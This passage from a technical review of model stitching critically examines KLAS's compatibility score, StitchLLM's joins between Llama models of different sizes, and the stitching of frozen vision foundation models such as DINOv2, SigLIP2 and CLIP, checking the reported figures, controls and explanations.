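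The larger gain is hard to interpret. If the area were the average accuracy over the range of FLOPs, an improvement of 0.06 would mean an average gain of six percentage points. But the largest improvement Sanyal and colleagues report at any level of FLOPs is 1.21 points, and KLAS's Swin hybrids average 83.76% accuracy, which is below the area of 0.895. The calculation must rescale the accuracies or cover different ranges for the two systems. The accuracy figures are easier to trust, and by that measure the improvement seems modest.

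The other comparisons gave small gains. The area rose by 0.014 for ResNet-18 joined to ResNet-50, 0.006 for LeViT and 0.002 for ResNet-18 joined to Swin-Ti. Only the last of these pairs combines different kinds of architecture, where a good measure of compatibility ought to help most, and there KLAS did almost no better than SN-Net. On the segmentation task ADE20K, hybrids of Swin-Ti and Swin-B improved by 0.1 to 0.9 points of mIoU. Each of these results is a single figure with no estimate of variation between runs.

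### How well the score predicts accuracy

The appendix to KLAS reports a more direct test on the Swin hybrids. Sanyal and colleagues calculated how well each score predicted the drop in accuracy, which is the target's accuracy minus the hybrid's accuracy after tuning.

| Score | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| KLAS score Γ | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| CKA calculated within each class | 0.51 | 0.46 |
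| Mean squared error | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| CKA | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Γ from probes trained on shuffled labels | 0.19 | 0.16 |

A rank correlation of 0.81 is high for a score calculated before any hybrid exists, but larger hybrids are usually more accurate, and the appendix doesn't compare the score with a prediction from size alone. Among the nine DeiT networks in SN-Net's main table, FLOPs and accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.98. If the Swin hybrids are similar, an engineer could predict their accuracy very well from FLOPs alone, without measuring similarity.

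KLAS uses its score for the harder task of choosing among hybrids with similar FLOPs. The appendix doesn't report the correlation within each interval of FLOPs, which would show how well the score does this. The closest available evidence is the experiment with fixed anchors, in which KLAS's choice of blocks made only a slight difference.

All these accuracies were also measured after 50 epochs of joint training. Sanyal and colleagues say in one place that KLAS requires training only the stitching layers, but they took their settings from SN-Net, which trains the whole network by default. If they trained the whole network too, a high correlation would mean that Γ predicts which blocks adapt well to each other, but not necessarily which blocks fit together without further training. The paper has no results from frozen hybrids for comparison.

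### Agreement about classes

Shuffling the labels used to train the probes reduced the correlation from 0.84 to 0.19. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that labels are essential to the score. CKA also improved when they calculated it separately for each class, which supports this conclusion. So Γ mainly measures whether two blocks support the same decisions about ImageNet's classes. That is sensible for choosing ImageNet classifiers, but narrower than agreement between representations. Two blocks could allow equally good guesses about the class while keeping different information about position, texture or lighting, which later blocks might need.

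The shuffled-label test is less informative about the rest of the representation because a linear probe can learn almost nothing from random labels on more than a million images. Its predictions should be nearly the same for every image, so comparing two such probes would give little information even if the underlying features matched perfectly.

Sanyal and colleagues also claim that a low KL divergence indicates similar representations, which a simple stitching layer could convert into each other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a low KL divergence does not, in general, imply similar representations. They study models that compute class scores from a vector of features with a linear layer, then convert the scores into probabilities with softmax. A block with a probe attached has this form.

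If two such models have the same number of features and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then, under a mild condition, an invertible matrix converts one set of features into the other, and a stitching layer could supply that matrix. But if the probabilities are only nearly the same, such a matrix may not exist. In their counterexample, two models put every input in the same class but arrange the classes differently, so that classes close together in one model's feature space are far apart in the other's. Lengthening the weight vectors of the final layer raises the probability each model gives to its chosen class. This can bring the KL divergence between the models arbitrarily close to zero without changing the features, so there is still no matrix that converts one arrangement into the other.

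Nielsen and colleagues also found a similar mismatch in practice, in CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well but had clearly dissimilar representations. Their proof shows only that misleading pairs exist, and it relies on very confident predictions, which probes on middle blocks are unlikely to make. The problem may therefore seldom affect KLAS there. It is more likely to affect how KLAS chooses anchors, which is by comparing final predictions, because well-trained classifiers are often very confident.

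### The Llama test

Sanyal and colleagues also tried KLAS on two language models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The smaller model supplied the early layers, and the probes predicted the next token instead of an image class. For comparison, they made hybrids using ESTA's rule, which takes the first k layers of the small model and the remaining layers of the large one.

They tuned every hybrid for ten epochs on 60% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 40%. They scored the answers with ROUGE, which counts the words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) that an answer shares with a reference answer.

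| Method of choosing the join | Parameters (billions) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTA's rule | 1.6 | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| KLAS | 1.4 | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| ESTA's rule | 2.7 | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| KLAS | 2.6 | 0.645 | 0.379 |

KLAS did better at both sizes with slightly fewer parameters. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from only two comparisons on a benchmark of 817 questions. Overlap with a reference answer is also a poor measure of truth, since a false answer can share most of its words with a true one. Sanyal and colleagues give no scores for the intact 1B and 3B models after the same tuning, so it isn't clear whether a hybrid was worth making at either size. The two Llama models also share an ancestor, Llama 3.1-8B, so a score that finds good joins between them might do less well with unrelated models.

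## StitchLLM: joining language models of different sizes

He et al. and Sanyal et al. both tuned their Llama hybrids before testing them, so neither experiment shows how well the blocks worked together before tuning. In *StitchLLM*, Hu, Li et al. (2025) kept all the blocks frozen and trained only the stitching layers. They also tried to join two generations of Llama, with poor results.

### Bursts of requests and few model sizes

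A company that runs a language model for many users cannot predict its load. In one record of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, the number of requests could change from 1 to 68 in less than a minute. When there are more requests than the GPUs can handle, providers often send some of them to a smaller model, which Hu and colleagues call model-level routing. But there are few sizes to choose from, as their figures for Llama 3 show:

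| Parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 3.8 | 11.2 | 29.8 | 260.4 |
| Time to first token (ms) | 45 | 53 | 69 | 1,445 |
| MMLU accuracy | 33% | 60% | 67% | 80% |

MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. When a provider falls back from the 70B model to the 8B, the MMLU score drops by 13 points at once, and when it falls back from 3B to 1B, the score drops by 27. During the switch, the GPUs also have to hold the weights of both models, which leaves less memory for requests when demand is highest.

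According to Hu and colleagues, training even a small Pythia model takes more than 24 GPU-days. Hybrids take less GPU time to train, and because they share blocks with the models they are built from, a server does not have to load a second complete model.

The same group had earlier built *BlockLLM* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a system for clusters that serve many fine-tuned versions of one model. It was mainly meant to avoid storing duplicate weights, but it also joined LLaMA models of different sizes. *BlockLLM* used one linear stitching layer for all depths, with the position of the join as an extra input. It trained this layer on MMLU, so a good MMLU score would have been weak evidence that the layer worked in general. StitchLLM trains a separate layer for each join on C4, a large collection of web text.

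### Frozen blocks and one matrix

Suppose the first 24 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 blocks feed into the last four of Llama 3.2 1B's 16. The source (StitchLLM's "bottom") outputs vectors of 4,096 numbers and the target (StitchLLM's "top") takes vectors of 2,048, so the stitching layer is a 4,096 × 2,048 matrix. This matrix has 8.4 million trainable parameters, out of about 6.3 billion parameters in the hybrid.

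The two cuts are at the same relative depth. If the source has L_s blocks and the target has L_t, a hybrid that uses the first i source blocks skips about i × L_t/L_s target blocks. (The paper's formula has this ratio upside down, so after 16 blocks of the 8B model, the hybrid would continue at block 32 of a model that has only 16.) Hu and colleagues put a join after every source block, which gave 112 stitching layers for their Llama 2 group and 92 for Llama 3. The Llama 2 group included TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that a separate research team trained from scratch using Llama 2's tokenizer and much of its design.

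The training loss leveled off after about 2,000 steps. Hu and colleagues list training times of 2 to 6 GPU-hours, depending on the widths. Four of their five times are identical to those in "BlockLLM", which used different training data, so the figures are probably only a rough guide. If each of the 204 layers took that long, the total would be about 400 to 1,200 GPU-hours, compared with the 370,000 GPU-hours Meta used for Llama 3.2 1B alone.

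The paper gives two different training losses. The text uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token, but the algorithm uses the mean squared error between the hybrid's output and the input text. Cross-entropy is almost certainly correct. Token IDs run into the tens of thousands, so squared errors would be enormous, while the scale of the published loss curves ends around 10.

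Balogh and Jelasity found that a matrix trained with cross-entropy may lead to correct answers through abnormal activations, so the choice of loss affects what a successful join can show about whether the models are compatible.

### Which joins held up

Hu and colleagues tested six pairs of models on MMLU and four other benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) and Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns). They report that large-to-small hybrids filled the gaps between the original models.

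Hu and colleagues found that small-to-large hybrids, which begin with blocks from a small model and end with blocks from a larger one, did worse on MMLU than either source model. They conclude that the early blocks matter most for knowledge and reasoning, and StitchLLM uses only large-to-small joins, the opposite of SN-Net's rule.

Many large-to-small joins failed too, usually because the hybrid had too few source blocks. As the join moves deeper into the source, MMLU accuracy stays low and fairly flat, then jumps at a particular block. For Llama 2 13B, the jump comes at block 15 of 40. Across the Llama 2 group, the good region after the jump is about 1.3 times as long as the bad region before it. For Llama 3 the ratio is 1 to 2.33, so only joins in roughly the last 30% of the source do well. Qwen 2.5 models have two boundaries between good and bad regions, at blocks 7 and 47 of 64 in the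 32B version. The good joins are presumably at the two ends, since a very early join leaves the smaller model almost intact.

StitchLLM keeps a hybrid only if its accuracy falls between those of its two original models. This filter seems to have removed half of the 40 large-to-small joins between Llama 2 13B and 7B. Most of the discarded hybrids were probably less accurate than the 7B model, despite being larger. For Llama 3, a good hybrid needs about 22 of the 8B model's blocks. Even if its later blocks come from the 1B model, such a hybrid has nearly 6 billion parameters, so the gap between 3 and 6 billion remains.

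Hu and colleagues attribute the failures with few source blocks to incompatible features. But the boundary could also mark the depth at which the source has computed the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the network only has to choose one of a few options. If Llama 2 13B has usually done this by the middle of its depth, a later join only has to pass the choice to the target for output, while an earlier join has to pass on everything the target needs to compute the answer. The position of the boundary fits this explanation, because in the Llama 2 group it was near the middle whether the target was Llama 2 7B or the much weaker TinyLlama.

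One way to check would be to remove the target's blocks and train a matrix from the source's activations straight to the output layer. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing stitching with skipping every block after a given point. They found that stitching gave a more stable balance of accuracy and efficiency, but they mention no training for the shortened models, while each hybrid had a trained matrix.

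StitchLLM also tests a bigger stitching layer, with three matrices and ReLU functions between them. For joins from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B, this raises the number of trainable weights from 12.6 million to 38.8 million. Accuracy improved and changed more smoothly with depth. So using a single matrix was part of the problem, although the bigger layer may also be performing some of the missing blocks' computation.

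All five benchmarks are multiple-choice, and such tests can miss a lot of damage to a model. *NinaXander* describes a frozen hybrid with the first five blocks of a Pythia transformer and the last 27 of RWKV, a recurrent language model. The hybrid answered 62.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, about the same as RWKV alone (61.8%). But on Wikipedia text its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV. The adapter between the two parts had been trained only on instruction data. StitchLLM's training on general web text should reduce the problem, but Hu and colleagues report no test of how well its hybrids predict or write text.

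### Serving requests with mixed blocks

Hu and colleagues compared StitchLLM with model-level routing on two GPUs, using the Azure request times and MMLU questions.

| | Llama 2, whole models | Llama 2, StitchLLM | Llama 3, whole models | Llama 3, StitchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 38% | 39.7% | 42.7% |
| Time to first token (ms) | 112 | 101.6 | 99 | 91 |
| Parameters used per request (billions) | 12.29 | 10.75 | 5.96 | 5.07 |

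StitchLLM was more accurate and faster in both comparisons. It improved time to first token by 9% for Llama 2 and 8% for Llama 3, less than the 18% stated in the paper's introduction.

The accuracies are also strangely low. Based on the MMLU scores that Hu and colleagues list for the intact Llama 3 models, any mix that averages 5.96 billion parameters per request should get at least 57% right, but the accuracy in the table is 39.7%. Perhaps requests that failed under heavy load were counted as wrong. The gain may still be real, but it is unclear what the percentages measure.

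Mixing blocks creates a memory problem that image classifiers do not have. A language model writes one token at a time, and each attention step compares the newest token with all the earlier ones. The server stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token in each block so that it does not have to recompute them. *NinaXander* reports that this KV cache takes up 512 KiB per token for the Pythia model, or 2 GiB for a text of 4,096 tokens. Llama 2 7B has the same depth and width, so its cache is the same size.

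The keys and values in a block depend on the activations that enter it. Suppose a server is halfway through an answer with Llama 2 13B and switches to a hybrid with TinyLlama at the back. The TinyLlama blocks have no keys or values for the text so far. Copying them from an intact TinyLlama would not work, because its blocks received different activations. Unless the server has saved the activations at the join, it has to run the earlier text through the front Llama blocks again. The cache for those Llama blocks stays valid, which is a practical advantage of keeping the same large model at the front.

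If another GPU already has the right cache, StitchLLM copies part of it and recomputes the rest. Recomputing has to start from the first token because later keys and values depend on earlier tokens, but copying can start from the last token and work backward until the two meet. If the server can recompute r tokens per second and copy c, n tokens take n/(r + c) seconds, which is less than either method needs alone. The scheduler also sends each request to a GPU that already holds its cache when possible.

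Hu and colleagues report that StitchLLM cut 95th-percentile latency (the waiting time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed) by 33.5%, raised GPU utilization by 20.1%, and achieved 1.71 times the throughput of model-level routing. But "BlockLLM", an earlier paper by Hu and colleagues, had already reported all three figures from a test on twelve GPUs serving 20 fine-tuned applications, where the baseline deployed each application's model separately. Two such different experiments are very unlikely to have given identical results, so the accuracies and times in the table are better evidence for StitchLLM, though they have problems too.

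### Why Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not fit together

The most informative experiment in "StitchLLM" joins Llama 2 7B, the source, to each of two targets, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 1B. Both targets use vectors of 2,048 numbers, so the stitching layers are the same size. Joins to TinyLlama worked much better, although Llama 3.2 1B is the stronger model. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure with Llama 3.2 1B to "structural incompatibilities" between the decoder blocks of different model families, and they restrict StitchLLM to joins within a family.

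StitchLLM does not specify which structural differences are responsible. The obvious candidate is grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share their keys and values, but it does not explain the result because Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama both use it, while Llama 2 7B does not. The blocks otherwise have much the same design.

Separate training cannot be the whole explanation either. Zhu and colleagues found no sign of shared weights between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that Meta started Llama 3 from new random weights. But TinyLlama also started from its own random weights, and a different developer trained it.

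The tokenizers are a more likely cause. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Llama 2's has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000, so the two often cut a sentence in different places, and the same number usually stands for different pieces of text. In the cross-family hybrid, the front was trained to read Llama 2's tokens, while the output layer scores Llama 3's. Hu and colleagues do not describe how they handled this mismatch.

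Both simple ways of training the stitching layer have a problem. If the correct answers are Llama 2 token numbers, the matrix has to make the frozen output layer give high scores to tokens that mean something else. If they are Llama 3 numbers, the next token may begin partway through a token the source has already processed. The hybrid could therefore fail even if a matrix could convert one model's features into the other's perfectly. The mismatch should be worst at late joins, which work best within a family, because the source's activations there increasingly represent its own next token.

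In their limitations section, Hu and colleagues list consistent tokenizers and vocabulary sizes among the conditions for stitching. They add that mismatches are infrequent, which is true of most pairs they tested, but nearly all of those pairs came from one model family.

*NinaXander* gives further reason to doubt the structural explanation. Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent network, differ far more than two generations of Llama, yet frozen hybrids of the two scored well above chance on science questions at every depth tested. A hybrid of 17 Pythia blocks followed by 15 RWKV blocks, joined by a linear map, scored 57.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The two models share a tokenizer and were pretrained on the same text collection. Either may have helped, and the result doesn't separate their effects.

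There is little other evidence on the question. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), for example, also covers only models from one family that share a tokenizer. A better test would join Llama 2 7B to a model with a different design but the same tokenizer. Another would keep Llama 3.2 1B as the target and train a new output layer for Llama 2's tokens. If that hybrid still failed, the structural explanation would look much stronger.

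### How closely the Llama models are related

Hu and colleagues' joins within the Llama 3 group are weaker evidence of compatibility than they first appear, because the smaller models were made from the 8B model they were joined to. Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B, according to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). It then trained them using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets, according to its *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card.

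Zhu and colleagues traced this ancestry by matching all 28 blocks of the 3B model, in order, to blocks of the 8B model, which left only the 8B model's blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 unmatched. They also matched 13 of the 1B model's 16 blocks.

StitchLLM's rule about proportional depth therefore places many of the 3B model's blocks close to their original positions in the 8B model. For example, after the first 16 blocks of the 8B model, a hybrid continues with block 15 of the 3B model, which began as block 16 of the 8B model. The stitching layer still has to reduce the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 3,072, and later training changed the smaller model's weights, but the two networks did not have to develop matching features independently.

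The Llama 3 models' shared ancestry did not make early joins easy, however. Good joins covered only about 30% of the source's depth, compared with more than half in the Llama 2 group, where the models had separate starts. Shared ancestry alone therefore doesn't explain which joins succeed. Pruning and further training may have changed the smaller Llama 3 models a great deal, or Llama 3 may compute its answers in later layers.

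| Source and target | Relationship | Same tokenizer? | Frozen large-to-small joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B or 3B | Target pruned from source | Yes | Good only at late joins |
| Llama 2 13B and 7B | Separate starts, same developer and data | Yes | Good from about the middle |
| Llama 2 7B or 13B and TinyLlama | Separate starts and developers | Yes | Good from about the middle |
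| Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B | Separate starts, same developer | No | Much worse |

TinyLlama is the fairest test here of whether independently trained models can be joined, because its developers trained it on their own mix of data rather than pruning it from a Llama model. The two models' training data probably overlaps, since both draw heavily on the public web, and their shared tokenizer removes one of the main obstacles. Still, one matrix was enough to connect frozen blocks from the two models, at least in the second half of the source model.

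It is less certain how much TinyLlama's blocks contribute to these hybrids. TinyLlama on its own does little better than guessing on MMLU, so most of a hybrid's knowledge must come from the Llama 2 blocks in front. The late joins work, which shows that TinyLlama's last blocks can pass on an answer that the Llama 2 blocks have mostly computed. Hu and colleagues did not test the same joins with random weights in the TinyLlama blocks, which would have shown whether those blocks needed to be trained.

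## Joining frozen vision models trained on different data

Image models don't use tokenizers, which can be incompatible, so they allow a cleaner test of models whose training had little in common. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined frozen vision foundation models, which are large image networks pretrained on huge general datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The models differed in both training data and training objective. Lenc and Vedaldi had already joined frozen networks trained on different datasets, but all of those networks had learned to classify labelled photographs.

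### Four models of one design

The main experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP2. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million internet images, without labels or text, by learning to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same image. SigLIP2 learned mainly by matching web images to their accompanying text. Further tests add DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 trained on a larger collection, and CLIP, an older model trained on about 400 million captioned images.

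DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP2 and DINOv3 are more varied than the anchors of SN-Net or StitchLLM, but they still have a lot in common. All four are ViT-L vision transformers, with 24 blocks and vectors of 1,024 numbers. DINOv2 and CLIP cut a 336-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, while SigLIP2 and DINOv3 cut a 384-pixel image into patches 16 pixels wide. Both give a 24-by-24 grid, so each patch vector corresponds to the same part of the image in every model. The training objectives overlap too, because SigLIP2's training also included self-distillation, the method behind DINOv2.

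For most tests, Mai and colleagues used fMoW (Functional Map of the World), a set of satellite images labelled by land use, such as airfield, port or hospital. Their version has 62 classes, 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images. A linear classifier trained on the intact models' final features reached 46.7% accuracy with DINOv2 and 53.5% with SigLIP2.

### Matching features without labels

The default stitching layer is a two-layer perceptron, which is a matrix followed by a ReLU and a second matrix. Let a be the source's activations at the join, b the target's own activations at the same depth, and T the target's remaining blocks. The simplest way to train the stitching layer S is to minimize

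‖S(a) − b‖²,

averaged over the training images. Mai and colleagues call this layer feature matching. It has the same aim as SN-Net's least-squares calculation, and it needs only stored activations, so neither model has to run during training.

After this training, the converted activations were very close to the target's own at the join. But the hybrid's final features were much further from the target's final features, especially when the join was early. To see why, write the converted activations as b + e, where e is a small error. The remaining blocks then give approximately

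T(b + e) ≈ T(b) + Je,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of T. Because T is a chain of blocks, J is the product of one such matrix per block. Suppose, with an invented number, that each block enlarges a certain kind of error by 20%. After a join at block 22, two blocks remain and the error grows 1.4 times. After a join at block 2, it passes through 22 blocks and grows about 55 times. Layer feature matching has no way to avoid the errors that will grow, since it penalizes an error of a given size equally in every direction.

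Mai and colleagues' remedy, final feature matching, compares the two models at the end instead:

‖T(S(a)) − T(b)‖².

This is roughly the size of Je, so training concentrates on the errors that the later blocks amplify. The drawback is that every training step has to run the target's remaining blocks and send gradients back through them. Mai and colleagues found that training this way greatly reduced the final mismatch for early joins, while the mismatch at the join itself stayed about as low as before.

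Neither method uses labels. The table gives fMoW accuracy after a linear classifier was trained on the hybrid's final features, the only training that used labels.

| Join after block | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, matched at the join | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, matched at the end | 51.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
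| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, matched at the join | 29.9 | 32.4 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, matched at the end | 46.4 | 47.1 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 48.8 | 50.8 |

I think that the second and fourth rows are the paper's best evidence of compatibility.

Over the six joins, the hybrids averaged 53.7% with SigLIP2 as the target and 47.3% with DINOv2, each slightly above the intact target model. So each model's later blocks could produce equally useful features from the other model's early features, even though the stitching layer was trained without labels. The differences between neighboring joins follow no clear pattern and are probably noise.

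If each hybrid is measured against its own target, neither direction of joining has an advantage once the features match at the end. The supplement instead concludes that joining a weaker source to a stronger target works better than the reverse, because the hybrids ending in SigLIP2 always scored higher. But these hybrids learned to imitate SigLIP2, which is the more accurate model on this task.

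### Training on the task

The third loss is the ordinary task loss, which trains the stitching layer and classifier to reduce the hybrid's errors in classifying labelled images. Earlier studies generally found that this worked better than matching features at the join. With foundation models, it worked better at late joins but failed badly at some early ones, so Mai and colleagues used final feature matching first and then trained on the task.

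| Join after block | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, task loss only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, both stages | 51.7 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, linear layer | 26.1 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, task loss only | 38.7 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, both stages | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
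| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, linear layer | 50.3 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 71.9 |

At block 2, the first stage raised the accuracy of the DINOv2-to-SigLIP2 hybrid from 25.1% to 51.7%. Mai and colleagues attribute the original failure to optimization. The stitching layer starts with random weights, and its only training signal travels back through 22 frozen blocks from a single summary of the image. Final feature matching gives a much richer signal. For each image, it provides targets for 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or almost 590,000 numbers, while the task loss provides only one of 62 class names.

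The explanation fits, since a good stitching layer existed and training on the task alone did not find it. Previous failures to stitch frozen models at early joins may therefore be weak evidence about whether the models were compatible. But the first stage does not always help. At block 6, it made the SigLIP2-to-DINOv2 hybrid 2.9 points worse.

The rows for a linear layer are the best evidence of compatibility, because a perceptron can compute new features as well as convert old ones. At block 2, a linear layer reached only 26.1% from DINOv2 to SigLIP2, so that join needed the perceptron. At every later join in either direction, the linear hybrid was within four points of the perceptron hybrid, and at two joins it was better. So from block 6 onward, a single linear layer was nearly enough to connect two models trained on different images in different ways.

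Mai and colleagues also tried using one of the source's own blocks as the stitching layer, with a low-rank correction to its weights. They expected this to be the most expressive choice, because attention lets patches exchange information, but it usually did worse than the perceptron. They suggest that some mismatch is useful because it lets information from the source through. A simpler explanation may be that a block adds its output to the residual stream, so the source's activations also pass through it unconverted, and a low-rank correction has limited ability to compensate.

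### Why late joins score higher

Accuracy in the last table rises with the depth of the join, from about 52% at block 2 to 72% at block 22. This seems to reverse the earlier finding that joins near the input are easiest. Mai and colleagues suggest that early blocks hold features specific to each model's pretraining, while later features are easier to transfer.

The label-free results don't support this. With final feature matching alone, the DINOv2-to-SigLIP2 hybrid scored 51.4% at block 2 and 54.7% at block 22, so the depth of the join made little difference. The steep rise appears only with task training, which added 0.3 points at block 2 and 17.1 at block 22. Most of the rise therefore comes from learning the task, because a stitching layer close to the output can adapt the features to satellite images much more easily than one with 22 frozen blocks after it.

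The stitching layer has ample capacity to do so. A plain linear classifier for fMoW has 63,550 trainable parameters, whereas even a linear stitching layer adds more than a million. Comparing a hybrid with intact models with only a classifier added is therefore unfair, as Mai and colleagues recognized.

### The self-stitch control

The self-stitch control tests whether a hybrid's gain comes only from the added stitching layer. For a hybrid that joins SigLIP2 to DINOv2 after block 22, one control has SigLIP2 on both sides of the layer and the other has DINOv2 on both sides. If the layer alone produced the hybrid's gain, the controls should gain as much. The need for such a check had become clearer after *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) stitched networks trained on unrelated tasks and even on clustered noise.

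| fMoW accuracy, join after block | 6 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 (control) | 41.5 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 (control) | 50.5 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 55.8 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

At block 22, the better hybrid scores 72.2%, which is 18.7 points above the better plain classifier (53.5%). But the better control scores 69.9%, so joining two different models accounts for at most 2.3 of those points, and adapting to the task accounts for the rest. The comparison with plain classifiers therefore greatly exaggerates what the second model contributes. The small gain doesn't count against compatibility, since the hybrids lost nothing by using another model's blocks.

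Mai and colleagues interpret the remaining gain of 2.3 points, or 37 of the 1,612 test images, as a fusion of the two models' strengths. The SigLIP2-to-DINOv2 hybrid was right on 163 images that the DINOv2 control got wrong, and wrong on 126 that the control got right. If the hybrid and the control were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time, ignoring differences between training runs. This result alone would be weak evidence, but the same pattern appears at several other joins.

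The supplement also compares the hybrids' and controls' answers on individual images. The SigLIP2-to-DINOv2 hybrid was right on 47 images that both controls got wrong, but wrong on 40 that both got right. Most of its advantage came from the 313 images that only one control got right. The hybrid got 194 of these right, compared with 164 for the DINOv2 control, as would be expected if it combined information from both models. But two training runs of a single model would also disagree on some images, so comparing the hybrid with a second run of each control would show how much of this pattern is specific to using two models.

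The controls are much less useful at early joins. At block 6, both score below the plain classifier on the same model. The DINOv2 control scores 41.5% against the classifier's 46.7%, and the SigLIP2 control scores 50.5% against 53.5%. A control can match the plain classifier if its stitching layer passes activations through unchanged. A perceptron with enough hidden units can do this by adding a constant large enough to make every number positive before the ReLU, then subtracting it afterward. The stitching layers in these controls must therefore have trained badly or overfitted.

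The problem is even clearer on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of photographs of 102 aircraft models. At block 6, the control that feeds DINOv2's features back into DINOv2 reached 37.8%, while the hybrid that feeds SigLIP2's features into DINOv2 reached 80.7%. DINOv2's later blocks are almost certainly at least as compatible with DINOv2's own features as with SigLIP2's, so the hybrids' large leads over the controls at early joins are mostly due to weak controls.

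The controls may also have been trained differently from the hybrids. Mai and colleagues write that both used the same loss, and they label the results as coming from the two-stage method, but their diagram of the control shows only the task loss. If a DINOv2 control had gone through feature matching first, it should have started near 46.7%, because it only had to reproduce its own features, and its fall to 41.5% would be strange. If the controls did skip feature matching, they should be compared with hybrids that also skipped it. At block 22, those hybrids scored 68.6% and 70.1%, about the same as the controls' 69.9% and 68.9%. The apparent fusion at that join would then come from the extra stage of training.

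Results on other datasets mostly favor the hybrids. On 106 moth and butterfly species from iNaturalist, the hybrids joined at block 22 scored 92.8% and 91.9%, against 91.2% for the better control. On the segmentation task ADE20K, they scored 51.4 and 51.2 mIoU, against 50.9. On FGVC-Aircraft, however, one hybrid scored slightly below the better control at block 14 (87.6% against 88.1%) and another did at block 22 (91.0% against 91.2%), although Mai and colleagues say that the hybrids consistently beat the controls.

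### CLIP as source and target

The largest exception involves CLIP. The table shows its fMoW results in both roles.

| Join after block | CLIP → CLIP (control) | CLIP → DINOv2 | CLIP → SigLIP2 | DINOv2 → CLIP | SigLIP2 → CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.5 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 59.8 |
| 14 | 63.1 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| 18 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| 22 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

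Hybrids joined at blocks 18 and 22 scored four to six points below the target's own control when CLIP was the source. Hybrids with CLIP as the target did as well as any others, and the one from SigLIP2 to CLIP reached 73.2%, the highest fMoW score in the paper.

Mai and colleagues suggest that a strong target can't recover information that a weak source has discarded, while a weak target can still make good use of rich features. This is convincing, but a source can be weak in this sense without scoring poorly with a plain classifier. CLIP scored 46.4% on that test, almost the same as DINOv2, and fell behind only when a stitching layer could adapt its features to the task. CLIP was a good source at block 14, where its hybrids beat both controls, but a poor one at block 18, and its own control also dropped between those two depths. This suggests that CLIP's later blocks probably discard details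 that matter in satellite images but rarely in captions.

The conversion itself was probably not at fault, since CLIP's late hybrids still beat CLIP's own control.

Mai and colleagues report ten hybrids of four models joined at block 22, and in every one, the source did better with another model's last blocks than with its own. This makes it harder to credit the gains to the target's blocks. Even CLIP's last blocks improved DINOv2 by 2.0 points and SigLIP2 by 3.0. Each model may have something to add to every other, or the controls may be at a general disadvantage. One could test this by removing the last blocks and training a perceptron and classifier directly on the source's features from block 22. If that did as well as the hybrids, the target's blocks would be contributing little.

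### The Stitch Tree

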